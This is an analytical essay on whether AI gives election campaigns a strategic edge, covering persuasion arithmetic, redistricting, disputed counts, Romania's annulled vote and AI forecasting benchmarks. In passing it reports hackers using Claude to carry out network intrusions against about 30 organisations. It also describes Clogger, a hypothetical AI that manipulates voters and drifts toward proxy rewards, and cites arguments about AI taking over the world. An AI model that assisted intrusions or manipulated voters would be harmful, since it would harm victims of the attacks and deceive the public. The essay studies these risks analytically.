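Suppose that two campaigns each hold 100,000 AI conversations in a state with five million voters, and that each permanently wins over one in a hundred of the people it talks to. Each takes 1,000 voters from the other, so the margin doesn't change. If one stopped, its margin would fall by 2,000 votes, so both have a strong reason to continue. If one had a 50% more persuasive system, it would gain a net 500 voters from the other, which would improve its margin by 1,000 votes, or 0.02 percentage points.

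Conventional advertising shows how much of a campaign's effort its rival may cancel out. Between 28 September and 11 October 2026, spending on ads supporting Senate candidates came to $267 million for Republicans and $196 million for Democrats, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026). At the $200 per net vote that Hewitt and colleagues assumed, Republicans would have gained about 1.3 million votes in those two weeks and Democrats about 1 million. The Democratic gain would have cancelled out nearly three-quarters of the Republican one. The real gains were probably smaller on both sides, since another ad adds little when voters have already seen dozens.

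A campaign's successful experiment may therefore have no detectable effect on the election result. A campaign can also lose part of a measured effect because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, an AI conversation may replace other persuasion the person would have received. If a voter chats with a candidate's AI system and then doesn't open the door to the same candidate's canvasser, the campaign gains only the difference between the effects of the two conversations.

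### What could keep an advantage on one side

Copying a campaign tool is often easy. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. It has customers in both parties, and they could in principle buy much the same service. Saikat Chakrabarti, a Democratic House candidate in California, had three staff members use AI to write replacements for nearly all the software his campaign would otherwise have bought. He lost, but he showed that a small campaign now needs little money to get tools that once required a large budget.

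Rival campaigns don't always copy each other's use of AI. The Republican share of spending on AI-made ads rose as the campaign went on, so Democrats were not catching up. They may have thought the ads didn't work, and some had other objections. KIOS reports that Scale to Win, which provides texting for progressive groups, considered generative AI too risky because a chatbot could give false information or say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, said that concerns about the environment and jobs also hold Democrats back. An advantage can last for a while if the other side refuses to use the tool, but only until that side thinks refusing is hurting its chances of winning.

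AI makes messages cheaper to produce for every campaign, so it gives a rich campaign little extra advantage in producing them. A larger budget still buys more of voters' attention, though the gap in exposure can be smaller than the gap in spending. By mid-October 2026, Democrats had caught up with Republicans in the number of Senate ads on broadcast television while still spending less, probably in part because federal law entitles candidates to lower rates than outside groups pay.

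Exclusive access to a better model would give a campaign little advantage on its own, because rivals can make a small open model about as persuasive as some larger commercial ones, and reach matters more than persuasive skill. The advantage would be larger if the model could get far more people to reply, because every later step in the chain would then involve more people.

The companies that run AI systems and social networks already have that reach. At least 38% of voters had received election information from an AI search summary, according to the consultants' association. In a state with five million voters, that is 1.9 million people. If answers that favoured one candidate permanently switched one in a hundred of those people from the rival, the candidate's lead would grow by 38,000 votes, or almost 0.8 points. The rival couldn't buy the same access at any price. The case is hypothetical,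 and a short summary is probably much less persuasive than a conversation, but the companies' existing reach is the only one of these advantages that avoids the problem of finding listeners.

Campaigns are already trying to influence chatbots' answers from outside. Some design their websites so that AI systems can read them easily, or add information to their candidates' profiles on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of elections. VisionHeight, a cybersecurity firm, found dozens of apparently AI-made websites that posed as local newspapers to get chatbots to favour certain congressional candidates. A rival can copy these methods unless the platform blocks them for only one side.

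Timing can protect an advantage for a few weeks. Defend Our Courts decided to build its assistant after seeing that most Wisconsin residents were still undecided less than two months before the election, so a rival with money and a willing supplier could probably have responded about as quickly. If a campaign waits until the last two weeks to release an assistant, the rival has almost no chance to copy it, and the assistant's effects have less time to fade. But voters in general elections have been hardest to persuade during those weeks.

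The data from these conversations may be harder to copy than the software. A campaign that has talked with 35,000 voters has scores and transcripts that its rival lacks. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told NPR that he expected consultants to use data from 2026 to target individuals in the next election. As with other personal data, the transcripts would probably help a campaign more in choosing whom to contact than in choosing what to tell them.

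## Disputed results and the work of governing

A strategist can plan towards a win condition only if the rules, the count and the declared result stay fixed. In American and Romanian elections since 2000, each of these has changed, sometimes after voting had begun.

### New maps before the vote

States with more than one seat in the House of Representatives elect their members from districts, and they usually redraw the boundaries once a decade, after the census. A party that controls the drawing can gerrymander, or shape districts so that its votes win more seats. In 2025, Donald Trump urged Texas Republicans to do this without waiting for the next census. ABC News' *National redistricting battle resumes as Mississippi weighs new Supreme Court borders* (2026) reports that eight Republican-led states adopted new maps, from which Republicans hope to gain up to 16 seats in total.

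No single authority decided which maps would apply. The table draws on the state-by-state guide in CBS News' *Did Republican efforts to redistrict the House turn into a dummymander?*

| State | Who wanted the new map | Who settled the matter for 2026 | Map in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Trump and the Republican legislature | The US Supreme Court, which let the map stand | New |
| California | The Democratic governor and legislature | Voters, in November 2025 | New |
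| Virginia | Democrats, with voters' approval in April 2026 | The Virginia Supreme Court | Old |
| Missouri | The Republican legislature | State and federal courts | Old |
| Indiana | Trump | The Republican-led state Senate | Old |
| Utah | Opponents of the legislature's map | A state court, which chose the replacement | New |

On 25 September, 39 days before polling day, Rosenbaum (2026) reported in *Supreme Court blocks Trump-backed Missouri congressional map* that Missouri voters would not use the new map from the August primaries in November. The justices wrote that restoring the new map "would usher in electoral chaos", according to CBS News' *Supreme Court again blocks Missouri's new congressional map* (2026). A campaign that had spent the summer contacting voters in the new district had to start again in the old one.

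Federal law now does little to stop a legislature from drawing districts for party advantage. Since 2019, federal courts have refused to hear claims that a map is unfair to a party. They still hear claims about race under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, but the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) made those much harder to win. A state now violates Section 2 only if the evidence strongly suggests that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Challengers must produce an alternative map, drawn without using race, that still meets the state's political goals, and show that party loyalty doesn't explain why Black and white voters choose different candidates.

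Most Black voters in the South support Democrats, so a legislature can defend a map that weakens Black votes by saying it meant to weaken Democrats. Mississippi's legislature did something close to this on 3 December 2026, when it passed new districts for the state's highest court, which is officially nonpartisan. The bill states that its drafters ignored race and tried to maximise the potential for electing Republicans, according to the Associated Press' *Mississippi lawmakers approve new state Supreme Court voting districts* (2026).

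State constitutions, state courts and voters can still stop a map, as they did in Virginia and Missouri, but the result can be hard to predict. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The fight over Georgia’s political maps isn’t over* (2026), election lawyers disagree about whether Georgia will vote in 2028 under the congressional and state legislative maps it passed in 2021 or the ones it passed in 2023 after a judge ordered more majority-Black districts.

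### A good score on the wrong votes

Drawing a district map resembles chess more than most campaign work does, because a computer can immediately score any proposed map by counting past votes within the new districts. But past votes are an imperfect guide to future ones. According to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama among U.S States where midterm GOP redistricting plans fell flat* (2026), Trump would have won more than 54% of the 2024 vote in all but one of the districts that Republicans redrew to gain seats. Republicans won only two of the seats they targeted, and across the eight states they lost a dozen more seats than they gained.

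A gerrymander can backfire because it spreads a party's voters more thinly. Suppose a state has five equal districts and Republicans have 56% of its voters. Under the old map, they have 65% in four districts and 20% in the fifth, so they win four seats. A new map gives them 56% in every district, so they win all five. If 7% of the voters in each district then desert them, they still win four seats under the old map, with 58% in each, but they win none under the new map because they have only 49% in every district.

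The 2026 losses don't show that this happened everywhere. In North Carolina, Republicans fell from 10 of the 14 seats to three, but the redrawing had mainly moved voters between two districts, so it can't explain the losses in the others. Adam Kincaid, who drew the Texas map, said that Republicans would probably have lost more seats there without it. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but nobody can rerun the election on the old lines to check it.

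*Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet*, from The Downballot, a newsletter that favours Democrats, gives a rough measure of the redrawing's effect. If everyone had voted as they did in 2024, Trump would have carried 234 districts on the 2026 maps, up from 230 on the earlier ones. A net change of four districts could decide control of a closely divided House, but it came nowhere near doing so in 2026, when Democrats gained more than 40 seats.

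### When nobody can agree on the count

Election law provides for close results. Ohio recounts automatically when the margin is half a percentage point or less, and one candidate for its state House led by 19 votes before a recount in November 2026, according to WVXU's *Election results headed for certification* (2026). Officials in six Ohio counties also had to decide whether to count ballots from people who had moved without updating their registration, and all six counties counted them.

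Florida's rules proved inadequate in the presidential election of 2000, when George W. Bush led Al Gore there by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Many voters had used punch cards, and the machines registered no vote if the paper was only dented or partly detached. State law told officials to look for a clear indication of what the voter intended, but counties disagreed about which marks met that standard. The dispute went through these steps:

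1. On 26 November, Florida's secretary of state certified Bush as the winner.
2. On 8 December, the Florida Supreme Court voted 4–3 to order a hand count of ballots across the state on which machines had found no vote for president.
3. On 9 December, the US Supreme Court halted that count. Three days later, seven justices found constitutional problems with counting similar ballots by different standards, and five ruled that there was no time to fix them.
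4. On 13 December, Gore conceded.

News organisations later paid a research centre at the University of Chicago to examine about 175,000 ballots that the machines had rejected. Its 2001 review found that Bush would have stayed ahead in the limited recounts Gore had requested and in the one the Florida court had ordered. If officials had reviewed every rejected ballot in the state, including those marked for more than one candidate, Gore would have led by between 60 and 171 votes, depending on the standard. The presidency was left in doubt because Florida, despite its clear rule for choosing a winner, had no clear rule for deciding what counted as a vote.

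In 2020, the count was much less doubtful. Joe Biden won Georgia by about 12,000 votes, and officials there counted the ballots three times, once entirely by hand. Trump and his allies filed more than 60 lawsuits over the election and lost nearly all of them. State officials certified the results and the Electoral College voted. Trump then pressed his vice president, Mike Pence, to reject some states' electoral votes when Congress met to count them on 6 January 2021. Pence refused, a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, and Congress finished counting early the next morning.

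Congress rewrote the rules for counting electoral votes in 2022. The vice president now has no power to resolve disputes over them, and an objection needs the support of a fifth of each chamber instead of one member of each. The change removes an ambiguity that Trump tried to exploit, but a losing candidate can still refuse to accept the result.

Local officials who object to a result now have little power to delay it. *How Elections Are Certified in Battleground States* (Karalunas, 2024) explains that state laws require them to certify. *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026) describes refusals in six counties that made no difference because the secretary of state had already certified the statewide result. One of the Republicans involved objected that the board could review only an audit of the count, not the security of the wider voting system. He said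 he wasn't claiming evidence of wrongdoing.

A former Michigan state senator made a similar argument before the state certified its 2026 results. When a member of the state board asked whether he had evidence that anything had affected the votes, he said he couldn't have any without inspecting the machines, according to CBS News' *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifiy midterm electon results* (2026). The board's two Democrats and two Republicans certified the results unanimously. Someone who demands proof that nothing went wrong can always ask for one more inspection, so a legal deadline has to end the dispute.

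KJZZ's *Arizona’s leaders certify midterm results. Counties don't claim fraud* (2026) reports that no Arizona county tried to avoid certifying the results, unlike in 2020 and 2022. That may reflect greater trust in the count, and may also reflect the Democrats' large national victory, which gave the losing side less reason to fight over individual counties.

### Romania's cancelled election

Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled the country's presidential election in December 2024 even though a recount had not overturned the first-round result. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate who had campaigned heavily on TikTok, came first in that round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. The court ordered the recount, then confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the president released intelligence files that described coordinated online accounts promoting Georgescu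 and spending his campaign had not declared.

On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court annulled the whole election. Romanians abroad had already started voting in the run-off. The judges relied on Article 146(f) of the constitution, which requires the court to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. They found that Georgescu's promotion, including an opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, had misled voters and given the candidates unequal chances.

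The court didn't estimate how many votes the online campaign had changed, and would have struggled to. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and shouldn't rely on classified intelligence alone, which outsiders can't check the way they can recount votes.

Romania reran the election in May 2025 without Georgescu. The election authority had refused to let him stand, and the Constitutional Court had upheld the decision. George Simion, another far-right candidate, won the first round with 41% but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, who got 53.6%. Simion conceded, then asked the court to annul this result too, but the judges unanimously refused.

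Under this kind of rule, a court can cancel a campaign's win because of how it gained its votes. Georgescu's supporters had no published threshold for how much hidden promotion the judges would tolerate. An AI system trained only to increase a candidate's votes would learn nothing about that risk until a court had cancelled the result.

### Why losers accept defeat

Al Gore conceded the 2000 US presidential election although he thought the Supreme Court had decided wrongly. Accepting defeat in this way is central to the political scientist Adam Przeworski's theory in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), which says that "democracy is a system in which parties lose elections." In his account, parties don't know the result in advance, can't reverse it, and expect another chance to win. They accept a defeat when waiting for that chance is better for them than fighting.

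A simplified version of the argument has losers accept defeat if

δ × p × V ≥ q × V − C

V is the value of holding office, and p is the party's chance of winning the next election. δ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of office because the party has to wait for it. If the party instead tries to overturn the result, q is the chance that it succeeds, and C is the harm that trying would bring, such as prison sentences or violence.

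Suppose holding office is worth 100 to the losing party (V), it discounts the next term by a factor of 0.8 (δ), and its chance of winning next time is 50% (p). Waiting is then worth 40. If an attempt to overturn the result has a 30% chance of success and loses the party 10 either way, the attempt is worth 20, so the party waits. But if the winner redraws the districts and cuts the party's chance next time to 20%, waiting is worth only 16, and the attempt becomes the better option. Losers therefore have less reason to accept a result if the winner uses office to make the next election unwinnable for them.

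Parties don't decide like a single calculating person, and many people accept defeat because they believe in the rules. *Losers' Consent* (2005), by Christopher Anderson and four colleagues, used surveys from established and new democracies to study how voters react to losing. People who had voted for the losing side were less satisfied with democracy and less likely to think the election was fair. The gap tended to be larger in newer democracies and among people whose party kept losing. It was smaller in systems that gave losing parties some share of power.

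These surveys measure attitudes, and a dissatisfied voter may still pay taxes and obey the new government. Leaders can also refuse to concede without stopping the electoral process. Senator Dan Sullivan had not conceded when Alaska certified his defeat in November 2026, according to KYUK's *Alaska certifies midterm election, starting the clock for challenges and recounts* (2026). He trailed by about 12,000 votes and had five days to go to court. Alaska law required a certified count and set a deadline for challenges, but it did not require his agreement.

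### Governing has no stopping rule

Once in office, the winners face a different kind of task. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, described it in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They contrasted social problems with tasks such as reaching checkmate in five moves, where the player knows the goal and can tell whether they have achieved it. They called problems such as crime and poverty "wicked", meaning hard to pin down rather than evil.

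People who disagree about the cause of a wicked problem also disagree about what would solve it. Such a problem has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Solutions are better or worse rather than right or wrong, and their consequences can last for decades. A government also can't practise freely, because every serious attempt changes people's lives. If it builds a motorway through a neighbourhood, it can't restore the neighbourhood to its earlier state and try again.

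Gerrymandering became a problem of this kind for Democrats after they won the 2026 midterms. During the campaign, they had to persuade voters in each district, and success was measured in seats. Shorman reports in *Voting rights, anti-gerrymandering bills on Dem's to-do list* that the incoming House leadership promised bills to ban gerrymandering and restore federal checks on changes to voting rules. To pass them, Democrats must persuade a much smaller group that is harder to please. With 56 senators, they need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, which blocks a bill by prolonging debate. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take 67 senators and two-thirds of the House. Any law that passed would still have to survive in the courts that decided *Callais*.

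The aim has also become less clear, because Democrats now control more of the maps. Maryland's voters have approved an amendment that makes it easier for Democrats to redraw the state's districts. The head of the party's national redistricting committee told ABC News that Democratic states should be ready to respond to Republican maps and that Congress should ban the practice. A candidate can argue for both, but a governor with a favourable map ready has to decide whether to sign it before any ban exists.

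If Congress passed the voting-rights bill, supporters could judge it by Black turnout or by the number of districts where Black voters can elect the candidate they prefer. These measures can move in opposite directions. Black turnout rose sharply across the South in 2026, just after *Callais* had weakened legal protection, and the law professor Travis Crum attributes much of the rise to anger at the decision. He thinks the ruling's longer-term effects will become clearer only after the 2028 and 2030 elections (WashU, 2026). By then, a different Congress could have changed the law again.

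### Votes don't say which policies people want

Winners often claim a mandate, an instruction from voters to carry out their programme. The political theorist Robert Dahl argued in *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990) that an election result can't support this claim. Ronald Reagan's allies claimed a mandate for his economic policies after he won just under 51% of the popular vote in 1980. The count showed that his voters preferred him to the alternatives, but not whether they wanted his tax cuts, disliked Jimmy Carter or always voted Republican.

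A candidate can win even if each of her policies is opposed by most voters. In this example, five voters care equally about three issues, and each votes for the candidate they agree with on more issues.

| Voter | Taxes | Health | Housing | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lee | Kim | Kim | Kim |
| 2 | Kim | Lee | Kim | Kim |
| 3 | Kim | Kim | Lee | Kim |
| 4 | Lee | Lee | Lee | Lee |
| 5 | Lee | Lee | Lee | Lee |

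Kim can beat Lee by three votes to two even if three of the five voters prefer Lee's policy on taxes, three prefer it on health, and three prefer it on housing. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. A real winner's vote total therefore can't rule out that most voters prefer the loser's policy on every issue, though the paradox doesn't show that this is usually the case.

Surveys can help, although they share all the problems of measuring persuasion. After the 2026 midterms, politicians gave different explanations for the result. In CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026), Vice President JD Vance blamed the war with Iran, while Trump thought Republicans had lost because he wasn't on the ballot. Democrats disagreed about what to do with their victory. Their Senate leader promised to wrap Trump in "legislative razor wire", but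 one of the party's new senators said he didn't want to spend two years on trials.

Even a genuine mandate may not last. Christopher Wlezien compared American public opinion with a thermostat in a 1995 paper, *The Public as Thermostat*. His model is

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of spending the public wants, P is the amount the government provides, and R is how much more the public wants. If people want $110 billion and the government spends $100 billion, R is +10. If the government responds by spending $120 billion, R becomes −10, although nobody has changed their mind about the right amount. Wlezien found that American opinion responded to spending in this way on defence and across a group of social programmes. For example, a majority of Americans wanted more defence spending in 1980, but far fewer did after Reagan began to increase it.

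The pattern depends on people noticing what the government does, so it should be weaker for obscure policies. Where it applies, it makes polls a poor reward for a system that learns by trial and error. A chess program's moves don't change what counts as checkmate, but a government that does what poll respondents want changes what they will want next, and support for a policy could fall because the government delivered it.

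### What makes a government legitimate

Legitimacy is a government's right to rule. Social scientists more often study whether people believe it has this right, because belief is easier to observe. But belief doesn't establish the right, since a dictator can persuade people with propaganda. David Beetham argues in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that legitimate power must follow established rules, that beliefs shared by rulers and ruled must justify those rules, and that people must express their consent, for instance by taking part in elections.

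Many voters can reject an election outcome even when it is lawful. Biden took office in 2021 after every state had certified its result, but surveys throughout his term found that most Republicans doubted he had won legitimately. The Romanian court had a constitutional power to protect elections, but many people who had voted for Georgescu thought it had stolen the election. Opinion polls can't settle whether the judges were right, but a ruling that they acted lawfully doesn't restore those voters' trust.

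Obedience isn't a decisive measure of legitimacy either, because people may obey out of fear or habit. High turnout can mean that voters trust the system or that they are alarmed by it, as Black turnout in 2026 suggests. A government could raise any of these numbers without becoming more legitimate. Compulsory voting, for example, would raise turnout even if nobody trusted the government more.

| | End point | Agreed scorer | Stable rules | Speed of feedback |
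|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Checkmate, resignation or a draw | Yes: anyone can apply the rules, including a program | Yes | Seconds or less in self-play |
| Election | A certified result, once any recount or court challenge is over | Usually: officials count and courts settle disputes | Mostly, but districts and procedures can change during the campaign | One official result after months, with proxies such as surveys in days |
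| Governing | None: terms of office end, but the problems continue | No: voters, courts and experts use different measures | No: the government can change many of them itself | Months to decades |
| Legitimacy | None: people can withdraw their support at any time | No: legality, trust and consent can conflict | No: standards differ between groups and over time | Polls take days, but a crisis may be the first real test |

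## Does a clear victory condition favour AI first?

An election has an end point and an agreed scorer, while governing has neither. This suggests an argument for expecting AI to give one side an advantage in elections first:

1. AI improves fastest at tasks where a person or a program can check success.
2. The official count checks success in an election.
3. Better campaign work wins votes.
4. A rival can't match the improvement before polling day.
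5. Therefore, a strategic advantage from AI will appear in elections before it appears in governing.

The first two premises are plausible, but "check" means something different in each. A machine learns from many quick checks that each use few resources, but an election provides only one check, after the campaign has made its last decision.

The conclusion also treats governing as a single task, but some parts of governing are easy to check. A tax office can find out whether the returns that an AI system flagged were fraudulent, and a purchasing department can compare the prices it pays. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?*, report that Albania has "appointed" an AI system as minister in charge of procurement, with the claim that it would be harder to bribe than a person. If AI does best at checkable work, it could help with this kind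 of governing as early as it helps with fundraising emails.

### What would reward Clogger?

Clogger, an imaginary campaign machine, is the extreme case of this argument. The political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig described it in a 2023 essay that Scientific American reprinted. Its only objective is to maximise its client's chance of winning. It would write individual messages for each voter, use reinforcement learning to make them increasingly likely to change that person's vote, and adapt to the voter's replies and to what had worked on other people.

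Clogger's messages wouldn't have to be about politics. Fung and Lessig suggest that it might bury a rival's messages under sports news, or run off-putting ads, such as ones for incontinence products, at the same time as those messages. If one party used such a machine, the other would probably have to respond with its own, called Dogger. The party with the more effective machine might then win the presidency.

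The better machine could decide the election only in a close race. Suppose Dogger's client is five points ahead in the state that will decide the election, and Clogger, the better machine, gains its own client a net point. With a standard deviation (σ) of 4 points, that raises Clogger's client's chance of winning from 11% to 16%, so Dogger's client still usually wins.

Clogger would also have trouble learning. Its real reward is the election result, which arrives after it has sent its last message, so during the campaign it would have to learn from substitutes for that result. Because the ballot is secret, even the result would not show which voters it had persuaded.

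| Signal | When it arrives | What Clogger might learn to do instead of winning votes |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and replies | Seconds to hours | Provoke people or make them curious |
| Donations and sign-ups | Hours to days | Please people who already support the candidate |
| Survey answers | Days to weeks | Change what people say, among those who answer surveys |
| Early-voting records | During the last weeks, in many states | Get people to vote sooner when they would have voted anyway |

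Early-voting records can mislead an AI about turnout, even though they seem the best of these signals because they show real votes while the campaign is still running. In the 2018 text-message test with Vote.org, the messages about early voting changed when people voted but not whether they voted. An AI rewarded for early votes would have been rewarded for those messages anyway. It could correct for this by not contacting some voters and comparing their turnout with everyone else's, but final turnout is known only after the election.

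Fung and Lessig expect Clogger to find strategies that no human campaigner would have considered, but these would be the hardest to evaluate because Clogger would have even less information about them. For example, if an incontinence ad made a voter stop reading the rival's message, none of the signals in the table would record that effect.

They also propose a label to tell voters why they are getting a message. In their example, Clogger predicts that the message will raise the recipient's chance of voting for Sam Jones by 0.0002%. If this means percentage points, sending the message to five million voters would gain Jones ten votes. By the sample-size formula for campaign tests, a campaign would need about 980 billion people in each group to detect an effect that small, which is more than a hundred times the number of people alive.

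The figure is only an illustration. Clogger could pool the results of similar messages to learn broader lessons, such as that renters respond to messages about rent. But it could never check most of its individual predictions, and its owners would have to guess how well its skill at getting replies and donations carried over to votes.

### Five tests for a checkable task

The AI researcher Jason Wei states the first premise most clearly in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" says that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how easy a solution is to verify. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but seconds to check. Anyone can propose a new diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

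A campaign plan is more like the diet. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. The table shows how elections and three kinds of work where AI has made rapid progress compare on each property.

| | Agreed idea of success | Fast to check | Many solutions checked at once | Low noise | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Yes, if there is an answer key or a proof that a program can read | Yes | Yes | Partly: each answer is right or wrong |
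| Code | Mostly: tests can miss faults | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes: the share of tests passed |
| Network attack | Yes: the intruder gets in or doesn't | Usually | Yes, on practice networks | Mostly | Partly: the number of steps completed |
| Election | Yes: the certified winner | No: months | No: one plan per campaign | No | Yes: the winning margin |

Recent results in the first three fields fit the law. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. It also reports that Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, has written about 90% of its own code, although that figure measures how much Anthropic uses the tool rather than how good the code is. In network attack, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the work in attacks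 on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, but the hackers could check them by trying to log in.

Elections do well on the first and last tests. The margin is a better score than most mathematics problems offer, because it distinguishes a narrow defeat from a heavy one. Wei points out that averaging right and wrong answers over many examples can also produce a graded score, but a campaign has only one result.

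Noise is a more serious problem. Suppose differences in campaign quality typically move the lead by one point, and everything else, such as the economy and the candidates, moves it by four. Quality accounts for 1² / (1² + 4²), or about 6%, of the variation in results. A system that adjusted its strategy after each election would mostly be responding to factors other than campaign quality.

Wei thinks people can make some tasks easier to verify by doing research in advance. A programmer who writes a good set of tests can quickly check any later version of the program. Campaigns do something similar when they recruit a survey panel or build a simulated voter. But the tests run the actual program, while people on a survey panel only report how they expect to vote.

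The law is a generalisation from partly selective experience. Wei notes that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, and that benchmarks which are hard to verify tend not to become popular. Researchers would therefore have fewer ways to notice progress on tasks that are hard to check. Persuasion may be one such task, since larger language models became somewhat more persuasive even without special training to persuade. AI could likewise improve at campaigning as a by-product of learning other things, without any reward from elections.

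### An AI adviser or an AI campaign manager

Barak and Edelman compare a company that has a human chief executive and AI engineers with one run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have much of an advantage. The equivalent comparison in politics is between a human campaign manager with AI staff and an AI campaign manager.

Their main reason is that the further ahead one looks, the harder the future is to predict. A sophisticated weather model is much better than simple rules of thumb at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but its advantage is much smaller for next month's. They expect the same of strategy, so that a better mind would gain less from planning ten moves ahead in politics than in chess.

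They also argue that distant rewards are hard to learn from. If each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a learner completes a ten-step plan about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) but a hundred-step plan only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰), so it would almost never see the reward for the longer plan. This applies less neatly to campaigns, because even a bad campaign gets a result, but it is hard to tell which steps produced it.

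The essay's statistical evidence is weaker. In Swedish army tests, mayors averaged a cognitive score of 6.2 and members of parliament 6.4, compared with 7.4 for doctors. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that long-range decisions depend less on processing information. But medical schools, unlike voters, select people by test results, and the scores can't show whether higher-scoring mayors govern better.

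They class winning a chess game as a short-term goal, and they list running successful campaigns in several countries as an example of the long-term planning that taking over the world might require. A single campaign falls somewhere between the two. Most of the work is short tasks that an adviser can do, but a few decisions, such as what the candidate should stand for, have consequences that nobody can judge until the campaign ends.

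Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence gives much advantage in social manipulation, which they compared to getting a dog to give up a bone. AI systems have since out-persuaded elite debaters in typed conversations, but the advantage disappeared when the systems had to write as slowly and briefly as people. It therefore came from writing more and faster rather than from deeper planning.

One reader objected that an AI system needs to find only one long-term strategy that beats people, and that a general tendency towards diminishing returns can't rule this out. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign gives the objection some support. Schneier and Sanders describe how it used social media to turn supporters into organisers among their own friends, which some journalists credited with winning him the presidency. Testing email subject lines would never have produced this new idea about how to campaign.

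As of November 2025, Schneier and Sanders thought no candidate had found an equivalent for AI. Their closest example was Takahiro Anno, who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar that answered 8,600 questions during a 17-day livestream. He finished fifth of 56 candidates and later won a seat in Japan's upper house. The attention the avatar attracted may have helped him as much as its answers did. If so, the next candidate to use one would gain less.

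### A prediction about forecasting

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, "say elections", especially if the people worked in teams with simple software. This matters for campaigns because a strategist who could foresee the result of each plan would have something like the simulator that elections lack.

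Their reason is what they call irreducible error, the uncertainty that remains because events are partly random. They think trained forecasters are already close to that limit. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the limit can move, for instance when polling improves, and that forecasting isn't like chess, where huge amounts of computation give a machine a decisive speed advantage.

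*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that apparent limits may only be human ones. Its example is protein structure prediction, where human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%. It also claims that AI was already falsifying Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting. But it cites evidence that AI had passed the median member of the public and was still about 20% behind superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained people, so this evidence did not falsify it.

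The gap then narrowed quickly. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in an earlier round, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

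"Indistinguishable" means that the test couldn't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to use statistics to compare them with systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and that some AI systems may be copying the odds on betting markets. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the point about teams matters because Narayanan and Kapoor specifically mention teams in their prediction.

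A more recent comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that sets a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's scores relative to the professionals' scores. Negative numbers mean the professionals were ahead.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
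| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference could easily be luck (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and AI systems together. In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

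So far, AI has caught up with trained people without clearly passing them, which is still compatible with the prediction. In a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, the blogger Scott Alexander proposed using this comparison to test whether AI levels off at the standard of the best humans, and he expected a decisive answer within two years. The last two Metaculus scores can't settle the question, because AI would score near zero whether it was levelling off at that standard or about to pass it.

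The reasoning behind the prediction already looks weaker. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is by a forecaster who used to doubt that AI was close to human performance and now works with an AI forecasting company. He thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do, since it finishes in half an hour what would take him a week. If he is right, forecasting is more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed.

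None of these tests concentrates on elections. Good Judgment compared its superforecasters with the betting site Polymarket on 16 Senate races in November 2026, but the comparison included no AI system. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market. Almost two-fifths of that difference came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. If he had lost, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk by about three-quarters. Sixteen races are too few to rank good forecasters, human or AI.

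### Forecasts that a campaign could use

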